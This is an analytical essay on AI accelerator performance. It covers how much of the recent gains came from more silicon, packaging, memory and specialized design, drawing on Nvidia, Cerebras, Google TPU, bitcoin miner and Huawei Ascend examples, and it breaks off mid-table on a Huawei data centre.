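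No wafer of that size is free of defects. At one defect per 1,000 mm², it would have about 46. Cerebras can still manufacture such a large chip because it divides the wafer into 900,000 usable cores plus spares, so a defect disables one tiny core instead of a whole die.

The main benefit is fast memory. The wafer has 44 GB of SRAM, a kind of memory that sits on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits. It can read this memory at 21,000 TB/s, more than 2,600 times the B200's bandwidth. But SRAM takes up a lot of room. At the usual six transistors per bit, 44 GB needs about 2.1 trillion transistors, roughly half of the 4 trillion on the wafer. The wafer has less than a quarter of the memory of one B200, even though it uses about 29 times as much silicon.

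A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in a 16-bit format, too much to fit in one wafer's on-chip memory. Cerebras can stream the weights from a separate memory unit, which gives up part of the speed advantage, or an operator can spread the model over several wafers, which again requires connections between chips. A wafer-scale chip has about 87 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly fewer than the H100, and its advantage over a GPU with the same total silicon is in moving data.

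### How much of the gain is spending

A thousand dies make either 1,000 H100s, with a combined 16-bit speed of 990,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 500 B200s, with 1,125,000 trillion. Each B200 is 2.27 times as fast as an H100, but the same number of dies provides only 14% more speed. A package with twice the silicon also costs about twice as much to make, so most of the per-chip speedup comes from buying more silicon in each package.

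The cost doesn't exactly double, because silicon is only part of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. PulseAugur's *epoch.ai*, a summary of that analysis, puts memory's share at 52% in early 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025. If memory is 63% of the cost, doubling everything except the memory raises the total by 37%. That would lower the component cost per FLOP but halve the memory bandwidth per FLOP.

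Nvidia's prices have not followed its silicon costs closely either. Epoch AI estimates that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. Buyers therefore paid much less per square millimetre for Blackwell than for its predecessor. Nvidia could afford this because it sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, but buyers can gain from a shrinking margin only until it runs out.

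Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's announced successor to Rubin, would double the number of dies in each package, as the B200 did after the H100. According to Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputer hardware, Nvidia presented it in 2025 as planned for the second half of 2027, with four reticle-sized dies, sixteen memory stacks totalling 1 TB, and 100,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4, twice Rubin's 50,000 trillion. The announced rack would reach 5 million trillion FLOP/s in FP8 across 576 dies, or about 8,700 trillion per die, almost the same as Rubin's 8,750 trillion.

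If Nvidia builds it as announced, the speed per package will double without any change in the speed per die. At Rubin's power per die, it would draw 4,600 watts. Nvidia could repeat this kind of step even if transistors stopped shrinking, but each doubling would need twice the wafers, memory and power.

### What a package adds beyond its silicon

Two dies in one package are still better than two separate chips, because data travels less far between them. The link between the B200's dies carries 10 TB/s, or 80 trillion bits per second, so each picojoule per bit adds 80 watts. If sending a bit between separate boards took five picojoules more than sending it across the package, the same traffic would use another 400 watts, equal to 40% of the B200's power.

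The saving on memory is even larger. Dally's figure for off-chip memory is 20 picojoules per bit. At that rate, moving data at Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would take about 3,100 watts, more than the whole package is allowed to draw. A chip can have that much bandwidth only because stacked memory beside the processor uses much less energy per bit.

Packaging also raises the share of a chip's peak speed that a program can use. Nvidia's H200 is an unusually clean test because it has the same die and FLOP/s as the H100 but more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investment firm's analysis, reports that the H200 achieves up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In FP8, the model's weights take up 70 GB, which leaves about 10 GB of memory for users' conversations on the H100 and about 70 GB on the H200, so an operator can serve far more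 people at once with the H200.

The benefit is so large because a chip generating text spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Compendium's *LLM Inference Optimization* gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights on an H100, ignoring that the model doesn't fit in one H100's memory. For each new token, reading the 140 GB of weights takes 42 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds.

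Delays that more bandwidth doesn't remove also limit a GPU's speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate that the B200's memory bandwidth would allow up to 3,047 tokens per second for a single user in one setup, and note that GPUs come nowhere near this. At such speeds, most of the time goes to starting and coordinating each small piece of work. GPU memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold per generation, while the delay before the first data arrives has not improved.

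### Where FLOP/s misleads

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to peak speed for comparing chips. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), it estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model acts as an agent. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens that the system has already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new ones. The index also takes into account support for short number formats.

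On the index, the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, scores eight times as high as the H200, and Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300. The next table compares those figures with the ratios of the chips' specifications.

| | H200 to GB300 | GB300 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Peak dense speed in the shortest format available | 7.6× (FP8 to FP4) | 2.3× (FP4) |
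| Memory bandwidth | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| Memory capacity | 2.0× | 1.0× |
| Inference Performance Index | 8× | 2.2× |

Peak FP8 speed understates the first step by a factor of three and overstates the second by more than 50%. Peak speed in the shortest format is more accurate in both cases, which suggests that much of the eightfold gain came from Blackwell's 4-bit circuits. Memory alone can't explain that gain, since neither bandwidth nor capacity more than doubled.

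The difference changes estimates of the world's total AI capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the agentic capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit FLOP/s. The agentic figure ranges from 4.2 to 5.1 because of uncertainty about sales. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the agentic capacity but only half of the peak computing power.

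These numbers are modelled, and when Epoch AI checked the index on Kimi K3, a large open model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the ratios between generations still hold. But if the H200 comes close to its predicted throughput because its software is mature, the real gain would be nearer fourfold than eightfold.

Published benchmarks give some idea of how much workload matters. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results, lists eight-GPU servers running DeepSeek-R1 at about 7,300 tokens per second per B200 and 8,800 per B300. The B300 was therefore 1.2× as fast, with 1.5× the dense FP4 speed and memory capacity but the same memory bandwidth. It was also 1.2× as fast on gpt-oss 120B. The servers came from different companies, so tuning may account for some of the shortfall from 1.5×.

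In the same results, connecting 72 GPUs in a rack changed throughput per GPU only slightly. A GB200 rack processed about 6,750 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, 8% less than the eight-GPU B200 server, and about 12,200 on gpt-oss 120B, 5% more. But Nvidia reports that the GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200 on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can serve at a required response speed. Epoch AI's eightfold gain per chip implies only about a fourfold gain per watt, since a GB300 may draw twice the H200's power. Nvidia chose the most favourable case, and the fast connections between the rack's GPUs probably matter most when every user needs quick answers.

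FLOP/s is an even poorer measure of usefulness for the inference racks that Nvidia builds with chips from Groq, whose technology it acquired in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a rack of 256 chips with about 500 MB of SRAM each and no HBM. The rack has a quarter of the FP8 speed of a Rubin rack but about 29 times its memory bandwidth. Serving one request at a time, it produced 3,431 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model, compared with 870 for the fastest public service, which had to share its hardware among customers. However, each chip has so little memory that holding this small model takes around 62 of them.

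Training depends less on memory than generating text does, so FP8 and 16-bit speeds remain a better, though incomplete, guide to training performance. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 rack would need. That fourfold gain is larger than the 3.5× increase in peak FP4 or FP8 speed and much larger than the 1.6× increase in 16-bit speed, so the projection relies on better utilization as well as lower-precision arithmetic.

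Independent evidence is still limited. Nvidia entered up to 1,024 Rubin GPUs in the latest round of the MLPerf training benchmark, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, but the largest GB300 entry used ten times as many. Software tuning raised Nvidia's results on unchanged hardware by 20% to 85%, depending on the model. That is more than the 14% gain in speed per die from the H100 to the B200, so comparing two generations with software of different ages can easily attribute software gains to the chip.

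## Bitcoin miners and Google's TPUs: the limits of specialized design

Adding silicon to a package raises its cost every time, whereas a better design gets more work out of the same transistors. The largest design gains come from specialization, which means building a chip for one kind of calculation and leaving out whatever that calculation doesn't need. A general-purpose processor can use almost all of an instruction's energy on work other than the calculation itself. *The Future of Computing*, a set of conference slides (Dally, 2019), gives the energy of one CPU instruction on a 28 nm process as 250 picojoules, of which the 16-bit addition uses 0.032 picojoules.

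A designer can remove that overhead only once, so further gains from specialization depend on how much later chips improve on the first specialized one. Bitcoin mining is a good test of this because the calculation stayed the same as the hardware changed. A miner repeatedly runs a function called SHA-256 on slightly different inputs until an output meets a condition set by Bitcoin's rules. Within a few years, miners moved from ordinary CPUs to ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips that do a single job).

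### Chip specialization return

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, separate what designers contributed from what better transistors contributed. Their measure is

chip specialization return = the chip's gain ÷ the gain its transistors alone would give.

If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone would have made it eight times as fast, the return is 10/8, or 1.25. The return reflects everything except manufacturing, including the algorithm, software, type of chip and circuit design. It falls below 1 if the new chip uses its transistors less well than the old one did.

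The difficult part is the denominator, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff take from a model built on the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The inputs are the process node, the die area or transistor count, the clock speed and the power limit. Where a manufacturer hasn't published the transistor count, the model estimates it as

transistors ≈ 4.99 billion × (area in mm² ÷ node² in nm²)^0.877.

It then calculates how many of those transistors can be active within the power limit. An 800 mm² chip on a 5 nm process could in principle have about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but an 800-watt limit reduces that to about 300 times.

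Nvidia's GPUs provide a rough check on the formula. It gives 3.7 billion transistors for the K20X, which has 7.1 billion, and about 106 billion for the H100, which has 80 billion. It therefore implies a 28-fold increase between the two chips, when the actual increase was 11-fold, partly because node names have exaggerated density gains. Most GPU makers publish their transistor counts, so the error matters mainly for chips without published counts, such as miners, where overestimating the increase in transistors would make the designers' contribution look too small.

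### What bitcoin miners gained

Between the first 130 nm mining ASICs and the 16 nm chips of 2016, hashing speed per square millimetre rose by a factor of 510. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute a factor of 307 to better transistors, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for everything else, the specialization return. On a log scale, transistors account for 92% of the gain. The specialization return did not improve in the last two years of the data.

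Design appears to matter more if the comparison starts with CPUs instead of the first ASIC. The best ASICs were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an AMD desktop CPU. Only about 600× of that came after the first ASIC, so the move from the CPU to the first ASIC brought roughly a thousandfold gain. If none of that thousandfold gain came from better transistors, which is plausible because the 130 nm process was already old by then, design accounts for more than half of the total gain on a log scale. Nearly all of design's contribution came from changing the type of chip.

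The miners' transistor gain was also unusual. Early miners used old, cheap processes, then moved from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months as electricity became their main cost. Much of the 307× was a one-time gain from catching up with the rest of the industry. AI chips started much closer to the newest process, so the miners' 92% share for transistors is a poor guide to how AI chips will improve.

Better algorithms did little for miners. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) describes a way to prepare work in software so that the chip needs fewer logic gates per hash. The method speeds up mining by about 20% and lowers energy and hardware cost by a similar factor. Fuchs and Wentzlaff treat it as a one-time gain and say that most miners otherwise rely on brute force, running as many copies of the same circuit as they can.

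### Video decoders, graphics and neural networks

The same method gives similar results for two other mature uses but a different result for neural networks. The neural-network chips compared are FPGAs, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Chips | Gain in speed | Specialization return | Projected further gain in speed | Projected further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
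| Bitcoin ASICs | almost 600× (per mm²) | about 2× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |
| Video-decoder ASICs | up to 64× | below 1× for the fastest | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| GPUs running games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the slowest. Its designers used the extra transistors to decode more of the picture in parallel, but the speed rose by less than the transistors allowed.

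For GPUs, Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared frame rates in 24 popular games. The first GPU design on a new process usually had a lower return than the last design on the old one, and the return recovered as designers learned to use the process. Over the whole period, the return hardly improved. Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal generation had about the same return as its 65 nm Tesla generation. But the comparison ends before matrix circuits were common, and frame rates don't measure any of the features Nvidia was adding for AI.

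Neural networks are the exception, and the most relevant row here. Engineers had been putting them on FPGAs for only about four years, all on 28 nm and 20 nm chips, so most of the gain had to come from something other than smaller transistors. Some of it came from the Winograd transform, a mathematical shortcut that reduces the number of multiplications in an image classifier. But the fastest designs had no better return than those just behind them, and were faster because they used more of the chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured.

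The projections wrongly assume that 5 nm would be the last process. TSMC now has a 3 nm process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin. Each projected range comes from two curves fitted to the best chips. In one, performance rises in proportion to what the transistors can do, and in the other it rises only with the logarithm. For video decoders, the projected further gain ranges from 3× to 130×, so the data constrain the answer very little.

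### Why later gains are smaller

Fuchs and Wentzlaff sort specialization techniques into three groups. Simplification means using less complex circuits, such as 8-bit integer multipliers in place of 32-bit floating-point ones. Partitioning means splitting the work among many copies of a circuit. Heterogeneity means building special circuits for particular steps, such as a unit for the nonlinear function that a neural network applies after each matrix multiplication.

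Each technique has a limit that comes from the calculation itself. Even the simplest circuit for addition needs some gates. Partitioning stops helping once every independent operation has its own circuit. At its extreme, heterogeneity replaces a calculation with a stored table of all possible answers, and the table grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way takes a table of 65,536 entries, and two 16-bit numbers take about 4.3 billion.

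Fuchs and Wentzlaff simulated accelerators for 16 programs, including encryption, sorting and matrix multiplication, on processes from 45 nm to 5 nm to see which techniques matter most. Partitioning contributed most to speed, and the manufacturing process contributed most to energy efficiency. Because partitioning uses more transistors, both gains depended on manufacturing. Designers who can't get or power more transistors lose their main source of speed gains.

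A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, calls bitcoin mining a case of "computational confinement". Mining computes a fixed function that is simple to implement in hardware, which leaves little to improve after the first reasonable design. How much this limit applies to AI depends on how fixed and simple its computations are.

### How closely AI resembles mining

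Bitcoin miners and TPUs are very alike in one respect. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which consists of multiply-and-add operations. The number of ways to build a circuit for a 16-bit multiply-and-add is about as limited as it is for SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin miners compute.

But a Bitcoin hash has to be correct to the last bit, so miners can't use shorter numbers, whereas AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 4 with little loss of accuracy. Bitcoin's rules also fix the algorithm, while AI developers can change a model to suit the chip. Nvidia, for example, developed its 4-bit training method because the hardware favours 4-bit numbers. Mining also needs hardly any memory, while a chip running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data. Designers can shorten that wait even when they can't improve the arithmetic circuits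 any further.

Dally's case for accelerators centres on the algorithm. His main example is Darwin, a chip design for assembling DNA sequences. Its designers first replaced the standard software with two algorithms that suit hardware better, which made the program 2.1 times slower on a CPU. Special circuits for aligning sequences then sped it up 380-fold, more memory channels gave another 3.9×, a dedicated on-chip memory 15.6×, and overlapping the two stages 1.4×, for a total speedup of about 15,000 times over the original software. Bitcoin miners can't replace their algorithm with one that suits hardware better, as Darwin's designers did.

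### Google's TPUs

The TPU is the best-known chip designed from the start for neural networks, and it has gone through enough generations to test whether design gains continue. Fuchs and Wentzlaff explain that Google built the first one because speech recognition alone would otherwise have forced it to double its CPU-based data centres. That chip's core is a grid of 65,536 circuits that multiply and add 8-bit integers. Each circuit passes its data to its neighbour, so one memory read feeds many multiplications.

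In 2017, Google's Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported that this chip ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU of the same period, with 30 to 80 times the operations per watt. The TPU used a 28 nm process, the same as the K80's and a generation behind the CPU's 22 nm, so its advantage did not come from better transistors. Some of it came from the 8-bit format. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed.

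Google's published specifications for the next generations allow a comparison in a fixed 16-bit format. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| TPU | In use from | Process | Transistors (billions) | Power limit (W) | 16-bit speed | Speed per watt | Speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 16 nm | 9 | 280 | 46 | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| v3 | 2018 | 16 nm | 10 | 450 | 123 | 0.27 | 12.3 |
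| v4i | 2020 | 7 nm | 16 | 175 | 138 | 0.79 | 8.6 |

The step from TPU v2 to v3 is close to a controlled experiment in chip design, because both chips use the same process and v3 has only a tenth more transistors. Google doubled the number of matrix units and raised the clock speed by a third, which made the chip 2.7 times as fast and increased its speed per watt 1.7-fold. This is a substantial design gain in a chip that was already specialized, and it is evidence against a strict reading of the accelerator wall. The gain probably also reflects the room for improvement left in v2, which was Google's first training chip.

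From v3 to v4i, most of the improvement was in energy efficiency. *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2021) describes v4i as an inference-only chip with four matrix units of about 16,000 elements each, the same number and size as in v3. Google used the 7 nm process to run these units slightly faster on much less power, and put more memory on the chip. As a result, speed per watt nearly tripled, while speed per transistor fell.

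Ironwood, the TPU that Google announced in 2025, reaches about 4,600 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, and Google says it is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as v2. That figure compares Ironwood's 8-bit speed with v2's 16-bit speed. If Ironwood runs half as fast in 16 bits, the like-for-like gain is nearly 15×, which puts it at about 2.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 2.25 trillion for Nvidia's B200. On that estimate, two experienced companies with quite different designs are within 10% of each other, as one would expect if 16-bit matrix arithmetic leaves little room for designs to differ in efficiency.

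### The case that accelerators keep improving

In his 2019 slides, Dally declares Moore's law dead and says accelerators can continue to scale in both speed and performance per watt. He argues that specialization improves efficiency, which allows more parallelism and therefore more speed. In his example, a 14 nm CPU takes 37 cycles and 81 nanojoules to do one step of a gene-alignment calculation. A specialized circuit on a much older 40 nm process takes one cycle and 3.1 picojoules. The circuit is 37 times as fast, and because it uses about 26,000 times less energy, a designer can run 4,096 copies at once for a total speedup of about 150,000×.

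This is good evidence that specialization can outweigh several generations of manufacturing. But the comparison is with a CPU, so it measures the first jump to specialized hardware, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff don't dispute. The 4,096 copies also need transistors. Of the 3.1 picojoules the special circuit uses, only 0.3 goes to logic and the rest to memory, so even a perfect logic circuit would save no more than another tenth. Dally likewise tells designers to treat the resources used by arithmetic as negligible, those used by memory as large, and those used by communication as prohibitive.

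Charles Leiserson and colleagues argued more broadly in *Science* in 2020 that, as transistor shrinking slows, performance gains will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. In their best-known example, a Python program took about seven hours to multiply two large matrices, and a version tuned to the processor ran more than 60,000 times as fast on the same computer. They also warned that such gains would be uneven and sporadic, unlike the steady progress that smaller transistors used to bring.

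Tuning can surely speed up most of the world's software. It helps AI training less, because chipmakers have already tuned matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. When Nvidia retunes its software for an unchanged GPU, training speeds up by tens of per cent, and occasionally a few fold.

### Were the GPU gains one-off?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who specializes in running models with short number formats, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. He says later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as matrix circuits and shorter number formats, and he thinks few such features remain.

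Dividing a GPU's speed by its transistor count gives a crude measure of specialization return for testing this. The measure counts any increase in transistor speed as a gain from design, so it tends to overstate what design contributed. The table uses speeds without sparsity and gives results in trillions of operations per second per billion transistors.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit speed per billion transistors | Speed per billion transistors in the shortest format |
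|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 6.0 | 6.0 (FP16) |
| A100 | 2020 | 5.8 | 11.6 (8-bit integer) |
| H100 | 2022 | 12.4 | 24.8 (FP8) |
| B200 | 2024 | 10.8 | 43 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 11.9 | 104 (FP4) |

The gains in the 16-bit column look a lot like those in mining. Speed per transistor doubled once, with the H100, and has not improved since. Google's v3 TPU had already reached almost exactly the H100's speed per transistor in 2018. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, the product of a 16-fold gain from more transistors and a 2-fold gain from using them better. On a log scale, added transistors therefore account for 80% of the increase. Some of the extra transistors came from larger packages, but most came from greater density.

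The other column supports Dettmers up to 2024, since the A100, H100 and B200 each gained by moving to a shorter or better-suited format and few formats remain. Rubin fits less well. It uses the same 4-bit numbers as the B200 but gets 2.4 times as much speed from each transistor, mainly through wider matrix circuits and a faster clock, so large gains are still possible without a new format. But Nvidia seems unlikely to repeat this many times, because wider matrix circuits take up a growing share of the chip, and memory bandwidth grew less than threefold while FP4 speed nearly quadrupled.

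In their survey of Nvidia's GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues write that specialization became a viable route to better performance "at least temporarily". They point out that the gains generally came with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike CPU gains when Moore's law was at its strongest.

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads low-level software work at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers vastly underuse their chips and that designing software and hardware together will bring another tenfold gain. Plushcap's *Research POV*, a third-party summary, reports him as saying that even state-of-the-art training often reaches only about 20% utilization. Together AI sells computing time and software that makes it go further, so it has a commercial interest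 in this argument.

Dettmers and Fu disagree less than their essay titles suggest. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), on which both men appeared in January, describes Dettmers as mainly worried about moving data between memory and processor, and slow data movement is also one of the main reasons utilization is low. Fu's gain from higher utilization is also limited. A run at 20% of peak speed can improve at most fivefold, so a tenfold gain would also need hardware twice as fast. Epoch AI's highest direct measurements were around 75%, and reaching that level would give a 3.75-fold gain. Even the full fivefold gain equals only about 1.1 years of growth in training compute at the rate since 2018, and a developer can get it only once, as with the gain from a new number format.

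## Huawei's Ascend chips: growth without the newest process

Nvidia and Google can move to a denser process when they run out of design improvements, but Huawei, the Chinese designer of the Ascend AI accelerators, mostly can't. US export controls bar it from using TSMC's factories and stop SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade. Ascend chips are therefore the closest thing to a test of how AI hardware improves without the newest processes. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) told a Huawei conference that mainland China would lag in manufacturing for a long time, and that Huawei would respond with new system designs and very large clusters.

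The test is imperfect because SMIC did not make most of the chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in the Ascend 910B and 910C on its 7 nm process. Huawei got around export controls by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The wafers yielded 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. These two chips show what a designer can do with a good 7 nm process. Epoch AI expects the 950 series of 2026 to be the first that depends mainly on SMIC.

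### From the 910 to the 950

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019 and was selling the 910B by early 2024. The 910C joins two 910B dies in one package and entered mass production in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The two versions of the 950 use the same compute dies but different memory. Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

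| | 910B | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production | by early 2024 | early 2025 | early 2026 | planned for late 2026 |
| Process | 7 nm, mostly TSMC | 7 nm, mostly TSMC | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+3 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | about 665 | about 1,330 | about 800 | about 800 |
| 8-bit speed | about 700 | about 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Speed in the shortest format | about 700 (8-bit) | about 1,500 (8-bit) | 2,000 (4-bit) | 2,000 (4-bit) |
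| Memory (GB) | 64 | 128 | 128 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | – | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Maximum power (W) | 400 | 700 | – | – |

The speeds and memory of the 950 are Huawei's figures. The die areas, the power limits and the 910B's speed come from Epoch AI's estimates, and the 910B figure assumes that its speed doubles in 8 bits. The 910C's 8-bit speed is calculated from a test by Huawei's engineers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,688 tokens per second per chip and 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second, which implies about 1,500 trillion operations per second.

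Essentially all of the gain from the 910B to the 910C came from adding a second die. Speed and memory both doubled, while transistor density did not change.

The 950 is a third slower than its predecessor in 8-bit arithmetic. The company shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve yield, since SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's. Speed per square millimetre rose only about 10%, from 1.13 to 1.25 trillion operations per second. Some of the silicon went into circuits that make the chip easier to program, including support for the programming style used on Nvidia's GPUs.

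The 950's headline speed is higher than the 910C's only because it uses a lower-precision number format. The 910C supports 16-bit floating point and 8-bit integers, and the 950 adds FP8 and a 4-bit format, MXFP4. The 950's 4-bit speed is a third higher than the 910C's highest speed. Huawei is therefore using up the same one-time gain from lower precision that Nvidia used two years earlier.

The 950's design depended on memory as much as on the process. Xu describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost version of HBM that Huawei developed itself. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, the slower memory used in phones and laptops, because a purported photograph shows it too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for reading prompts, which needs less bandwidth than writing answers.

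Huawei plans to double its chips' speed twice more, to 2,000 trillion FP8 operations per second with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and 4,000 trillion with the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would come close to the 4,500 trillion of Nvidia's B200, four years after that chip appeared. According to Epoch AI, the 960 will stay on the 950's process, and the 970 will probably move to one that is 20% denser. Density would then account for 13% of the planned fourfold gain, on a log scale. The rest would have to come mainly from larger dies and more dies per package, which SMIC's low yields make expensive.

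After that, Huawei intends to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports 54% higher density on a partly folded phone chip from 2026, but the first folded Ascend is not due until 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, the same defect rate would leave 12% of 800 mm² dies working. About half of two-layer phone chips would then work, compared with about 1% of two-layer stacks of the larger dies.

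### One cluster against one rack

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips closely enough for software to treat them as one machine. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Zuo and colleagues report that a chip loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with a chip in another server.

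Nvidia's contemporary system, the GB200 NVL72, fits 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. They are close enough to connect with copper cable, which is cheap and reliable but works only over short distances. Huawei's CloudMatrix spans multiple racks and needs optical links between them. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical modules in one CloudMatrix. They add that Nvidia announced a 256-GPU optical system in 2022 but dropped it because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable.

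The table's power ratio comes from Patel and colleagues, and its silicon areas are based on the die sizes above and Nvidia's roughly 1,600 square millimetres per GPU.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3× |
| Compute silicon (mm²) | about 511,000 | about 115,000 | 4.4× |
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7× |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6× |
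| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1× |
| Power | – | – | 4.1× |
| Speed per watt | – | – | 0.4× |
| Speed per mm² (trillion FLOP/s) | 0.59 | 1.56 | 0.4× |

CloudMatrix is much faster than Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei could match the NVL72's speed with 230 of CloudMatrix's 384 chips, but it would still need 3.2 times as many chips as Nvidia, 2.7 times as much silicon and about 2.5 times as much electricity.

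Huawei's system uses more power per FLOP than Nvidia's, partly because of its chips and partly because of the rest of the system. By Epoch AI's figures, the 384 Ascends can draw up to 269 kilowatts. Nvidia's 72 GPUs, at 1,200 watts each, can draw 86 kilowatts. Huawei's chips therefore draw 3.1 times as much power for 1.7 times the speed, or 1.9 times as much power per FLOP. The rest of the system, including the optical network that so many chips require, adds a further factor of 1.3.

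Patel and colleagues call the extra power relevant but not limiting in China, because the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. The extra silicon and memory are harder to obtain. CloudMatrix uses about 2.1 times as much memory per unit of speed as the NVL72, and fast memory is the component Huawei has the most trouble buying.

The older process explains only part of the 2.7-fold silicon penalty. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 has 65 million transistors per square millimetre, and its B200 has about 130 million. If the 910C is about as dense as the A100, density explains roughly a factor of 2, or 71% of the penalty on a log scale, and Nvidia's better use of its transistors explains the rest. The 910C, also made on a 7 nm process, delivers 1.55 times the A100's 16-bit speed per square millimetre and 1.4 times its speed per watt. These gains came from five more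 years of design, but they are small beside what Nvidia gained over the same years with a newer process.

The penalty nearly disappears when the chips generate text. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second per 910C running the DeepSeek-R1 model, while DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the model, averaged 1,850 per chip on Nvidia's H800. Both chips draw up to 700 watts. Text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where the 910C nearly matches Nvidia's chips of that generation. The comparison somewhat favours Huawei because its figure comes from its own test, while DeepSeek's comes from a live service with uneven demand.

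Huawei's next cluster, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips and is due in late 2026. Xu compared it with Nvidia's coming Rubin rack and claimed 6.7 times the computing power from 56.8 times as many processors. He counted each Nvidia die as a processor. Huawei uses 114 times as many chip packages, so it needs about 17 Ascends to match the computing power of one Rubin. Epoch AI points out that the 8,192 chips can't all communicate at full speed at once, as those in the 384-chip cluster can, so communication between distant chips may be delayed. Huawei hasn't published the network figures needed to tell how much this matters.

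### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images provide independent evidence of what Huawei has built. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, that uses 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI used signs such as spinning cooling fans and parked cars to judge when each building began operating, and estimated power from the cooling equipment.

The compute estimates are in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed.

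| Date | H100-equivalents | Power of the computing equipment (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 |
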